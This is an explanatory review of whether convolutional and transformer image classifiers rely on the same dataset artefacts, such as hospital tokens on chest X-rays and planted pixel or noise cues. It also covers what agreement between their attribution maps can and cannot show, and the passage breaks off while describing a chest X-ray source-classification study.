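# Do different convolutional networks rely on the same dataset artefacts, and what does agreement between their attribution maps show?

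## The question, the networks and the maps

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns to sort images into categories from labelled examples. It can learn to use anything in the examples that helps predict the label, including accidents of how the images were collected. A pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays is probably the best-known case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on new images from both and on images from a third source, the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). The network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC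 of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Indiana images, the same network scored 0.815. A trivial rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital test set.

Knowing which hospital system an image came from was therefore very useful, and a CNN could learn to identify it from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to do this, and it was correct on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps of that network's output showed strong contributions from the image corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side.

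To test whether pneumonia networks exploit such information, the team drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The fall on the Indiana images is uncertain, because that set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The rise at the training hospitals is much stronger evidence that the network used such information, because the cohorts differed only in how closely hospital was associated with disease.

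All the pneumonia networks in the study used the same design, DenseNet-121. Would a network with a different design, trained on the same X-rays, have used the same marks? And if heatmaps from several networks all highlighted the same corner of the image, what would that show?

### Artefacts, shortcuts and reliance

A *dataset artefact* is an image feature that predicts the label in one dataset only because of how people collected the data. Some artefacts, like the metal token, are easy to see once pointed out, but others are less obvious. Within Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a CNN could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department X-rays without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia (41.1% for portable inpatient scans, 32.8% for the emergency department). The reason, found only by later inspecting the images by hand, was that the departments used scanners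 from different manufacturers and the archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses an artefact, or some other cue that fails outside the training distribution (the kind of images the model trained on). For example, doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with chest tubes, so the tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with it. A network that detects the tube will do well wherever doctors have already treated the patients, but it may miss an untreated patient in an emergency department. This rule is a shortcut even though the tube is hardly peculiar to one dataset, since the treatment is the same everywhere.

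*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. A small fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape and location predict the training labels equally well, although people expect a classifier to use shape.

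A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. Reliance is a matter of degree. Covering the token might lower a pneumonia score from 0.9 to 0.2, or only to 0.88. A network can also rely on several features at once, such as the token and cloudy patches in the lung.

When several rules fit the data equally well, a network's *inductive bias*, the preference built in by its design and training, determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. For example, cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, whatever its architecture. Comparing architectures on one dataset varies one of these four components and leaves the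 other three more or less fixed. If the architecture has little influence on the choice of cue, different networks should pick up the same artefacts.

Architecture ought to matter in at least one case. In a footnote to the star-and-moon example, Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not, by design, use location as a shortcut. Elsewhere in the article, they write more cautiously that convolutions make it *harder* for a model to use location. The cautious version seems better, for reasons that depend on how the networks are built.

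### The networks

A convolution slides a small filter over an image and produces a feature map, which records how strongly each place matches the filter. The next layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The network families that recur in this literature all work this way and differ mainly in how they connect their layers.

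VGG has the simplest design of these networks. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked layers of 3×3 filters in a single chain, with up to 16 or 19 trainable layers in total. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same 7×7 window as one layer of 7×7 filters, but use 27 weights for every 49 in the larger filters. The chain ends in three large fully connected layers, which contribute to the 16-layer version's total of 138 million parameters.

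ResNet adds skip connections because very deep plain networks trained badly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images. They added each block's input to the output of its layers, so that the block computes y = F(x) + x and the layers need to learn only the correction F. This reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 28.5% to 25.0%. The paper calls these links "shortcut connections", but they are unrelated to shortcut learning.

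In DenseNet, each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers, concatenated rather than summed as in ResNet. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) applies this within blocks of layers whose maps have the same size, so a block of L layers has L(L+1)/2 direct connections instead of L. Since later layers can reuse early features without relearning them, each layer can be very narrow. The DenseNet-121 in the pneumonia study had about 7 million parameters, a twentieth of VGG's. In Inception, the design behind Google's GoogLeNet, each module runs filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) over the same input and joins the resulting maps.

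Despite these differences, the networks have a lot in common. Kaiming He and colleagues modelled ResNet's plain baseline on VGG and then added skip connections. VGG and ResNet were both trained on the same ImageNet photographs, using gradient descent with momentum and batches of 256 images. In medical imaging the overlap often goes further, because researchers seldom start from random weights. They take a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images, as Zech and colleagues did. Two fine-tuned networks of different design have therefore been trained on the same million or so photographs before being trained on any X-rays, so when they agree about a cue, the cause may lie in that shared training as well as in the X-rays.

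A filter responds to a star in the same way wherever the star is. ResNet and DenseNet then average each final feature map over all positions before they classify, which discards most of the remaining information about location. During training, VGG instead passes its final maps to fully connected layers with a separate weight for each position, so it can learn a rule such as "bright spot at the upper left" fairly directly. This difference may matter little for the metal token, which has a distinctive look that a filter can find anywhere, but it could matter a good deal for an artefact that consists only in *where* something appears.

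Two further designs serve as more distant comparisons. BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, is a modified ResNet that scores small patches of the image separately and averages the scores. Its output doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged, so it can succeed only by using local cues. The vision transformer cuts the image into patches and replaces convolution with attention, a mechanism that lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer, whereas a CNN has to build up long-range relations over many layers. If a vision transformer and a VGG pick up the same artefact, their shared design can explain less of the overlap than it could for a VGG and a ResNet.

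### How the methods produce a map

An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores each part of an image for its share in the model's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method as taking a model f and an image x and returning one score for each input value. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and the model's output for a given class is a single number. That number can be divided among the inputs in infinitely many ways, so every method needs some further assumption about what a "share" is, and different assumptions lead to different maps.

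The simplest gradient method measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. This is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, which the software computes in one backward pass through the network, and the map shows its size. Such maps tend to look speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. The plain gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. If a token has already pushed the score for "Mount Sinai" to its maximum, a slightly brighter token adds nothing, and the gradient there can be close to zero even though the token determined the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. The pixel attributions then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the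 baseline, a property that Wang and colleagues list as "completeness".

Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer. For each feature map Aₖ in that layer, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a single weight wₖ. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero, giving ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ). The result is smooth and easy to read but coarse. For a 224×224 image, the last maps of ResNet and DenseNet measure 7×7, so each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels, while VGG's last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid. Comparing maps of these two sizes requires rescaling one of them, and some disagreement may come from the difference in grids alone. Zech and colleagues made their hospital heatmaps with a closely related method, on a 7×7 grid.

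The remaining methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, usually with grey, and records how far the score drops. LIME divides the image into a few dozen regions, blanks out random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from the regions still present. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It scores each region by the average change in output when that region is added, taken over all the orders in which the regions could be added. There are too many orders to try them all, so in practice the software estimates the average. All three methods have to put something in place of what they remove, and Wang and colleagues point out that the score may then drop either because an important feature is gone or because the network was not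 trained on images with grey squares.

### How researchers compare two maps

*Cross-model agreement* is the similarity of the attribution maps that different models give for the same image. One family of measures treats each map as a list of scores and correlates the lists. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores, and a few bright spots can dominate it. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, so the order of the dim regions counts as much as the order of the bright ones. It can overstate agreement on X-rays, because two maps that both give low scores to the black border of the film will agree over a large area of no interest.

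The other family keeps only the top-scoring pixels of each map, such as the highest 10%, and measures how much the two sets overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set. The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the sizes of the two sets.

Suppose we divide a chest X-ray into a 4×4 grid, with the metal token in the top-left cell, and take the four highest-scoring cells from each network's map. Network A's are the token cell and three lung cells. Network B's are the same three lung cells and a different fourth cell. The two sets share three cells and cover five in total, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6 and the Dice coefficient is 6/8 = 0.75. Two random choices of four cells out of sixteen would share one cell on average, so this looks like strong agreement, even though only network A highlights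 the token.

Now suppose both networks highlight the token, along with three lung cells each, and have no lung cells in common. They share one cell out of seven. The IoU drops to 0.14 and the Dice coefficient to 0.25, no better than the random choices, although both networks highlight the one cell that matters for the artefact. An overlap score for the whole image can therefore be high when the networks differ on an artefact and low when they match on it, so a researcher studying an artefact has to look at the artefact's region.

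*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) found that retraining the same architecture with a different random seed can yield clearly different maps. The right comparison for the agreement score between a VGG and a ResNet is therefore a *retraining baseline*, the similarity of maps from one architecture trained several times. If maps from two ResNets have a similarity of 0.5, then 0.45 between a ResNet and a VGG is close to the most agreement one could expect.

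### Four claims about one bright corner

When a map highlights a token, it is easy to confuse several claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the artefact can be *decoded* from the model, meaning that someone could tell from the network's internal features whether the artefact is present. The pneumonia study provides plenty of evidence for a claim of this kind. Hospital system accounted for more of the variation in the network features of the X-rays than pneumonia did, and a CNN trained to identify the hospital did so almost without error. But a network may carry information that has no effect on its answer, and training a network to identify hospitals shows only that the information is available.

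The claim that the model relies on the artefact is causal, so the direct way to test it is to change the artefact and observe the output. An experimenter can cover the region and measure how well the model still performs (a masking test), or add a cue to the training images so that she largely knows in advance whether the model relies on it (a planted artefact). Zech and colleagues did neither with the token. Their engineered cohorts are good evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on something that differed between the hospitals, but they do not identify what it was.

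Retellings often omit this distinction. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay for general readers in The Gradient by three of the shortcut-learning article's authors, says that the pneumonia classifier "only looked at token types". But the token heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, and even that network could identify them without the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

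The claim that the maps *highlight the artefact's location* describes the output of an attribution method. A map can highlight that location when the network doesn't rely on the artefact, or fail to highlight an artefact the network does rely on. One bright Grad-CAM cell over the corner of an X-ray covers the token, but also the film edge and any text the scanner printed there. Some artefacts have no specific location, such as inverted colours, which affect every pixel. So do the traces of image compression that Zech and colleagues suspect may also reveal which hospital an image came from. A network could rely heavily on either one, and its map would have no particular spot to highlight.

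The strongest claim is that two models compute with the artefact in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) distinguishes a decision rule, which maps inputs to outputs, from the strategy that carries it out. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, use different procedures but return the same sorted list. Similar outputs are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. The same is true of similar mistakes, which the paper measures as error consistency, the extent to which two models err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

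Attribution maps do not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues list "implementation invariance" as one property of a good attribution method: two models that give the same output for every input should receive the same map, however they compute that output. This requirement is sensible if the map is meant to explain the output, but a method that meets it would give identical maps to two networks that sort by different algorithms, such as Quicksort and Mergesort.

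Geirhos and colleagues call the inference from similar results to similar methods the "same strategy assumption", and they warn against it with an example from animal research. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle differences of colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint. The experimenters had assumed that an animal that solves a colour task must do it by seeing colour. Geirhos and colleagues say people make the same kind of assumption when they think a network that recognises objects must use shape, as humans do.

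Their argument compares humans with networks or animals, not one network with another. The assumption is surely less rash for two networks, because a VGG and a DenseNet have far more in common than either has with a person. But the inference has the same form. If the maps from two networks both have a bright spot on the metal token, both networks might have a detector for metal discs. Or one might respond to the disc and the other to the letter stamped on it, and their 7×7 maps would look alike.

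## Experiments that plant an artefact and train several architectures on it

Zech and colleagues could not identify which difference between the hospitals their pneumonia networks used. An experimenter who plants the artefact herself knows what the cue looks like and how well it predicts the label, and she can produce the same image with and without it. If she trains several architectures on the same altered images, she can also compare how much each one relies on the cue. (Researchers use planted artefacts to test attribution maps too, because they know which region a correct map should highlight.)

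### How the experiment works

The experimenter starts with an ordinary labelled dataset, often CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as "bird" and "ship". She adds a cue that predicts the label to the training images, such as a white square whose position depends on the class. She trains each architecture on these images, and ideally also on the unaltered ones as a control. She then tests every network on new images in three versions: with the cue for the correct class, with the cue for another class, and with no cue.

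Suppose three networks would each score 90% if trained on unaltered images, and that after training on the altered ones they give these (invented) results:

| | Correct cue | No cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Network B | 99% | 90% | 15% |
| Network C | 99% | 30% | 4% |

The usual measure of reliance is the gap between the first two columns, accuracy with the correct cue and with no cue, which is 1 point for A, 9 for B and 69 for C. This gap understates B's reliance, because B's accuracy falls from 99% to 15% when the cue belongs to another class. Unlike C, which has learned little about the objects, B has learned to recognise them, but the cue overrides that knowledge whenever it is present. Several of the studies below report only how well networks do without the cue, and could therefore miss reliance like B's.

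### Noise that spoils the training of every network

The most direct evidence on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet comes from research with a different purpose, which was to stop companies from training on photographs that people post online. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed adding faint noise that makes the photographs useless as training data. The noise δ solves

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255,

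where f is a network with weights θ, L is its error, and x and y are an image and its label. In practice, the method trains a ResNet-18 for a few steps, adjusts the noise to *lower* that network's error on the images, and repeats this until little error remains. A new network trained on the noisy images can then reduce its error by learning the noise, and has little reason to learn what a bird looks like. The noise comes in two forms. One adds the same pattern to every image in a class, which makes it a planted artefact in the plainest sense, and the other computes a separate pattern for each image.

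Huang and colleagues trained four architectures on the noisy images and tested them on clean ones. With one noise pattern per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% to 16.9% for VGG-11 and from 95.1% to 14.7% for DenseNet-121. Guessing would give 10%. They generated the noise using only a ResNet-18, but it worked about as well on the other architectures.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives good reason to think that protective noise doesn't need a source network such as ResNet-18, whose particular preferences the other networks might partly share. The researchers first looked for what several kinds of protective noise have in common by fitting a linear model (one that scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values) to the noise alone. The model matched noise to labels with a training accuracy of at least 91.5% for every kind, compared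 with 49.9% for clean photographs. Noise of this sort is almost *linearly separable*, which makes it far easier to classify than the objects in the photographs.

They then made noise with the same property from random numbers, without using a network or photographs. For each class, they picked a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They turned each coordinate of a point into a block of 8×8 pixels, producing a coarse mosaic, and faded the mosaic until it was barely visible in a photograph. The same four architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 images with these mosaics added, scored between 10.6% and 28.3% on clean test images.

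The artefact had to be made of blocks to affect the networks. When Yu and colleagues instead gave each pixel its own random value, test accuracy stayed high, because the usual random cropping and flipping of training images made the cue ineffective. Shifting an image by a few pixels misaligns such fine noise but leaves a block pattern roughly aligned. Whether a network picks up an artefact therefore depends on both the artefact and how the images are processed during training.

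Linear separability is enough to make such a cue work, but it isn't required. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes a kind of noise called AR that also spoils training, although a linear model fits it with only 39.6% accuracy. Noise that *is* linearly separable is also easier to detect. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes training a linear network on a suspect dataset. Such a network reaches only 46.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, so a much higher score suggests that noise has been added. The protective technique has spread since then, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists versions for medical images, faces and music.

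### One pixel, six architectures

If noise covers the whole image, different networks may use different parts of it. A VGG might respond to the mosaic's upper half and a DenseNet to its lower half, and both would fail on clean images. A much smaller cue leaves less room for such differences. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in each training image. For each class, the method searches for the pixel position and extreme colour that would differ most, and most consistently, from that class's original images, then sets that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class.

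All six architectures trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images did badly on clean ones. DenseNet-121's accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 11.5%, ResNet-18's from 94.0% to 15.6%, and that of two compact vision transformers from 87–89% to about 18%. LeNet-5, a small early CNN, kept the most accuracy, at 22.2%, though it had only reached 70.3% on clean data. A ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 still ended up with a poor solution after fine-tuning on the altered images, which matters for the fine-tuned networks common in medical imaging.

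Networks that use this cue for a class must all use the same pixel, but they can detect it in different ways. The search allows eight colours, so colour alone could identify up to eight of the ten classes. A ResNet could therefore get most of the cue's benefit by detecting an isolated pixel of the right colour anywhere in the image, while a network with position-specific weights could learn the pixel's location. An attribution map would highlight the same pixel in both cases.

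Low accuracy on clean images is only indirect evidence that these networks follow the cue, since they might fail for some other reason. Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the wrong-cue test on ResNet-18, moving the perturbations onto other images. The network trained on single-pixel cues gave the answer matching the cue 72.4% of the time, and the one trained on Huang and colleagues' noise did so 49.0% of the time. A network trained on clean images did so about 10% of the time, which is chance. At least for ResNet-18, then, the planted cue explains much of the failure.

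### Taking the cue and taking it to the same degree

The table compares the standard CNNs' accuracy, in per cent, on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on clean images or on images with one of four cues: the two forms of noise from Huang and colleagues, the mosaics from Yu and colleagues, and the single pixel from Wu and colleagues.

| Trained on: | Clean images | Noise per class | Noise per image | Mosaic | One pixel |
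|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91–92 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 28.3 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | 94–95 | 16.4 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 94–95 | 13.5 | 18.9 | 14.9 | not tested |
| DenseNet-121 | 94–95 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 10.6 | 11.5 |

Every network in the table loses more than 60 points with every cue it was tested on, which is hard to explain unless they all rely on the cue. These experiments are poorly suited to showing whether they rely on it to the same degree. The cues are so effective that most scores are close to chance, where real differences in reliance would barely show. The tables also give a single figure for each network, with no spread over repeated training, so a difference of two or three points may be noise.

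VGG-11 may be a real exception. With noise per image and with the mosaics, it kept roughly 9 to 18 points more accuracy than the other three networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, VGG-11 scored 35.9% with noise per image and 18.1% with the mosaics, while the others scored 8–10% with both. Two research groups using different cues found the same exception, so it probably isn't a fluke of one training run. But on 100 classes of ImageNet, DenseNet-121 kept slightly more accuracy than the rest with both cues, and VGG-11 did no better than the ResNets. VGG-11 is also shallower than the other networks, so its depth could be responsible rather than its lack of skip connections. Without a wrong-cue test for each architecture, we can't tell whether VGG-11 relied less on the cue or just learned more about the objects alongside it.

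Changing how a network is trained can affect its accuracy far more than changing its architecture. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Huang and colleagues' noise, the six architectures' accuracy on clean images ranged from 19.6% (ResNet-18 with ordinary training) to 27.6%. Adversarial training, which distorts each training image to raise the network's error, increased ResNet-18's accuracy to 83.0%. When the training images contained both the noise and the single pixel, ResNet-18 reached only 10.6% with adversarial training, so the benefit of this training also depends on the planted artefact.

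### When several cues are equally good

In all these experiments, the planted cue is much easier to recognise than the real objects, so it is not very surprising that the networks rely on it. A more revealing experiment would include several simple cues that predict the label equally well and test whether the networks rely on the same one.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a test modelled on a card-sorting task from psychology. Suppose that in training every image of class 1 shows a small red square, every image of class 2 a medium green ellipse and every image of class 3 a large blue triangle. Size, colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. After training, the experimenter shows the network a small blue triangle. If the answer is 1, the network relied on size. An answer of 3 could come from colour or shape, so the test uses all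 combinations of the three cues and measures how often the answer agrees with each cue. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour agrees with colour 100% of the time and with any other cue 33.3% of the time.

The team trained three kinds of network (a fully connected one, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer), each from ten random starting points. On DSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, all three relied on colour far more than any other cue, with close to 100% agreement. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else. ResNet-20 relied on colour less exclusively and also used size, then shape, then orientation. When the team removed colour, the networks relied most on size.

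The result was similar on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had on DSprites. None of the three labelled cues could fully account for the networks' accuracy on new images like those in the training set, so the networks must also have used at least one unlabelled cue. Any planted-artefact experiment can miss such cues, because it measures reliance only on the cues the experimenter thought of.

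Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the order of preference depends on the cues and not on the architecture, and they explain it by how simple each cue is to describe. Because the three designs are so different, their agreement makes it likely that a ResNet and a VGG would also rank these cues in the same order, but the study includes only one convolutional network and so doesn't test this. ResNet-20 also used cues that the other two networks barely used, which shows that networks can share an order of preference but differ in how strong the preference is.

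### Which architectures rely on a cue most?

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compares a CNN, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network like the one in the star-and-moon example. Suhail and Sethi trained all three separately on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10, after adding a white square of 4×4 pixels whose position depended on the class. All three were almost perfect on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. The gap was largest for the transformer and smallest for the CNN on all four datasets. The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in charts.

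This order makes sense for a cue defined only by its position, which convolutional filters handle poorly and an MLP's position-specific weights can pick up directly. A transformer usually receives positional encodings, numbers added to each image patch to mark its place. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, also tried transformers without these encodings, which should make the cue harder to use. The paper contradicts itself on the outcome. According to its abstract, transformers without the encodings were especially prone to ignoring the real features of the image, but according to its results section, they did better than standard transformers and came close to the CNNs. The results section fits the explanation based on position, but neither version can safely be treated as established.

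The order may well not hold for other cues. The 2026 paper introduces a second cue, the brightness of a fixed region, but compares architectures only on the positional square. With Wu and colleagues' single pixel, which has a distinctive colour as well as a position, the two transformers kept slightly more accuracy on clean images than ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 did. The difference is small, and the transformers were trained with a different optimiser, but the result doesn't support the idea that transformers are always the most vulnerable.

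Suhail and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how much a network's weights change at each update, also strongly affected reliance on the square. Networks of all three kinds relied on it more at high learning rates than at low ones. Longer training on the altered images increased reliance too. These effects complicate any comparison in which each architecture trains with its own settings.

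Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that VGG-16 was slightly less affected by planted patterns than ResNets of three different depths. But VGG-16 failed to train at the ResNets' learning rate of 0.1, so they trained it at 0.01. If a lower learning rate reduces reliance on the patterns, as the later experiments suggest, the lower rate alone could explain the difference.

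In Yang and colleagues' other comparison, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a small CNN was less affected than MLPs of three sizes, which agrees with Suhail and Sethi's order. The number of weights did not explain this, since the CNN had more than the smallest MLP. Yang and colleagues suspected that more sensitive networks, whose output changes a lot when a few pixels change, might learn a small pattern more readily. To measure sensitivity, they blacked out a growing share of each image's pixels at random and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class. The MLPs were the least sensitive, with a confidence of around 0.9 after losing half the pixels. The small CNN was more sensitive, and the ResNets and VGG-16 were the most sensitive, to about the same degree. This ranking is evidence against the idea, although they treat it as support, because the MLPs were the least sensitive networks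 and yet learned small planted patterns most easily. The ranking also doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of dataset, since only the ResNets and VGG-16 were trained on CIFAR-10.

### Are planted cues too easy?

Planted cues may be easier to learn than natural ones. Most of the cues above are present in every training image and predict the label perfectly, and some were optimised to be easy to learn. A metal token on an X-ray, which is a natural cue, predicts pneumonia only imperfectly. Networks that all rely on a very strong cue might still differ in whether they rely on a weak one.

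One way to weaken a cue is to add it to only some of the images. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet-18 scored about 87% on clean test images, compared with less than 20% when all the training images had noise. A ResNet-18 trained on only the clean 20% scored 84.3%, so the noisy images had taught the network very little about the objects. It may have learned to recognise objects from the clean images while still following the noise wherever it appeared, like Network B in the invented example. Only a wrong-cue test could show whether the network had stopped relying on the noise.

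The cue can also appear in every image of one class and in none of the others. When only the bird training images had noise, ResNet-18 misclassified almost all clean birds but performed normally on the other nine classes. It had apparently learned to treat missing noise as evidence against the bird class. The chest-tube shortcut fails in a similar way on untreated patients, who have no tube.

Yang and colleagues went much further and added a pattern to as few as one training image out of 50,000 or more. They measured reliance with a *spurious score*, the share of test images for which

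f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > 1/K,

where f is the network's probability for the class that had the pattern in training and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if adding the pattern raises that probability by more than 0.1. The score changes only the cue and looks at the output, so it comes very close to the definition of reliance, and it can detect a Network B.

The strongest pattern, random noise over the whole image, raised the score significantly after one to three examples on all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the pattern's effect.

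Small or faint patterns were much less effective. A pattern's score rose with the total change it made to the pixels, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 depending on the dataset. For a small square in the corner, only the MLPs learned the association from fewer than 100 examples. The CNN needed somewhat more, and the ResNets and VGG-16 hardly learned it at all. The objection is therefore partly right, because the broad families differ in whether they learn a weak cue. The ResNets and VGG-16 still agreed with each other, in this case by not using the cue.

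The same study tested natural cues using NICO++, a dataset that labels each photograph with an object and a setting, such as autumn or grass. The team removed all the photographs with one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single class of object. If autumn appears only with aeroplanes, a network might start to label a bear in an autumn scene as an aeroplane. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs (less than 0.02% of the training data) were enough to significantly increase this kind of error. Networks can therefore pick up natural cues nearly as easily as planted ones, though not reliably. All nine trials used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so they didn't test whether a VGG or a DenseNet would make the same mistakes.

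*Shortcut Vulnerability in Medical CNN Architectures*, a University of Detroit Mercy poster by Oladipo and Pentsos, describes a suitable design for making that comparison with medical images. They plant cues in chest X-rays of children, train AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 on clean and altered versions, and measure how accuracy changes when the cue is present or absent. They also aim to find the filters in each network that respond to the cue, which would help show whether networks that use the same cue process it similarly. The abstract in the university's archive gives no results.

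## Audits of real datasets with more than one architecture

Nobody has a full list of the artefacts in a real dataset, so researchers can't add or remove them at will as they can a planted square. Two kinds of audit avoid this problem. In *dataset-source classification*, researchers pool images from several datasets and train a network to name the dataset each image came from. If the datasets were random samples from one collection, no network could do better than chance on new images, so one that does must have found a difference between them. In a *masking test*, researchers hide either the part of the image that should matter, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray, or everything else. Neither audit requires guessing what the artefact looks like, but a masking test requires knowing where the legitimate evidence is.

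### Naming the source of a photograph

Torralba and Efros devised source classification in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three collections of web images: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from across the web. All three are large and varied, so they should be hard to tell apart. Liu and He trained each network on a million images per collection and tested it on 10,000 new images from each, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

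VGG-16 identified the correct source for 83.5% of the images, ResNet-50 for 83.8%, a small vision transformer for 82.4% and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent CNN, for 84.7%. AlexNet, the 2012 CNN that popularised deep learning for images, scored 77.8%. Even a ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, which suggests that the differences are easy for networks to detect. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning did much worse, averaging 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

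To check whether the networks had simply memorised their training images, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With a small enough training set, the network could memorise which image belonged to which pseudo-dataset, but it did no better than chance on new images. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

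Compression traces and other low-level signatures explain only a small part of this. When Liu and He blurred all the images, added noise or distorted the colours, a ConvNeXt-T trained on them still scored between 75% and 81%. With the images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, it scored 68.4%. Much of the difference probably lies in what the pictures show. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, as one would expect from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain more advertisements and other digital graphics. DataComp images also tend to show a single object, possibly because its makers selected images that resembled ImageNet's.

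Because the datasets differ in so many ways, similar accuracy is weak evidence that the networks use similar cues. A VGG could recognise Flickr images mainly by their landscapes and a transformer mainly by their people, and both might score 83%. Liu and He compared the five networks only on accuracy, and write that the concrete form of the bias "remain[s] largely unclear".

### Naming the source of a chest X-ray

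Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained an AlexNet, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) to identify which of four public collections a frontal chest X-ray came from. The collections were NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States and PadChest from Spain, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each collection, converted them to the same size and file format, and made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

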